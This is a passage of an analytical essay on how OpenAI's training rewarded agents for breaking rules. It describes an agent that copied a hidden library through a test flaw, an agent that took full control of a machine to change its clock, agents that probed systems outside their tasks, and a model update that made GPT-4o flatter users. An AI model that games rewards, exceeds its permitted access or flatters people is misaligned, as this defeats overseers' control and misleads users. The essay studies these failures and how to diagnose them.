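OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which its interface didn't allow. It gained full control of the machine to change the time, and also received a positive reward. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks.

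As in the earlier experiments with easily exploited judges, a written rule has little effect when breaking it earns more reward. The difficulty of the tasks made the rule-breaking worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anti-scheming training had taught o3 and o4-mini to decline when, as here, finishing the task would mean breaking a rule.

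In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) concludes from the incident that rewarding a model for consistency with a written specification can be "very effective in the average case" but can also be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers and how well the model generalises from them. For example, Pachocki notes that the agents kept to a boundary against social engineering but violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

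This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the test results, in which Astra did well on explicit prohibitions and worse on limits it had to infer. It also fits the reward formula, which hardly penalises rare violations. Pachocki doesn't think training on well-chosen documents solves the problem either, because with enough later training on very hard goals, a model can learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to support whatever achieves them.

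OpenAI's response is mainly to widen the coverage of its training. It plans to use graders that look at how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping or asking for clarification when the task is broken. It is building training environments in which agents should distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original permissions, even after finding exposed passwords. It will also add material on agent safety to pretraining. Neither the alignment lessons nor the plan of action in the technical report describes putting a safety policy in the model's prompt during training. The new graders may work from written policies, in which case the model would learn about those policies only through its scores.

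### Tracing a failure to a training method

Suppose a released version of the lock-picking model explains how to open a lock even though the developer's policy forbids it. Several failures could have caused this, and a user would see the same answer in each case. The developer may have trained the model without the policy in its prompt, so it never learned to follow one. Or the policy may have been in the training prompt, but the grader let violations pass. Later training on other tasks may have weakened a rule the model once followed, or an operator may have left the policy out of the prompt.

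To tell these causes apart, an outsider needs to know whether the policy was in the model's prompt during training, whether the grader had it, and whether it was in the prompt when the model failed. Developers rarely disclose all of this. OpenAI writes that it teaches Astra to understand the Model Spec through many examples of how the principles apply in real situations. That could describe either deliberative alignment or training with the specification always in the prompt.

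Ahmed and colleagues recount that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, contrary to the Model Spec, and that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback. This explanation suggests that another reward outweighed the rule, but it doesn't show whether a different way of training on the rule would have prevented the flattery.

OpenAI has disclosed that the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without the system prompts it uses in its products. The prompt for Codex, its coding tool, includes instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall by more than 99% when they ran with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools).

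OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so either or both could have caused the drop. If the prompt did, the tested models may have been able to follow a written policy but had not been given one, and the missing text would explain much of their behavior. Testing all four combinations of old and new prompt and harness would separate the two effects. A further set of runs could use a prompt of the same length and style that permitted attacks on a simulated outside system. This would show whether the models respond to what the instructions allow or just become more careful when they see the production prompt.
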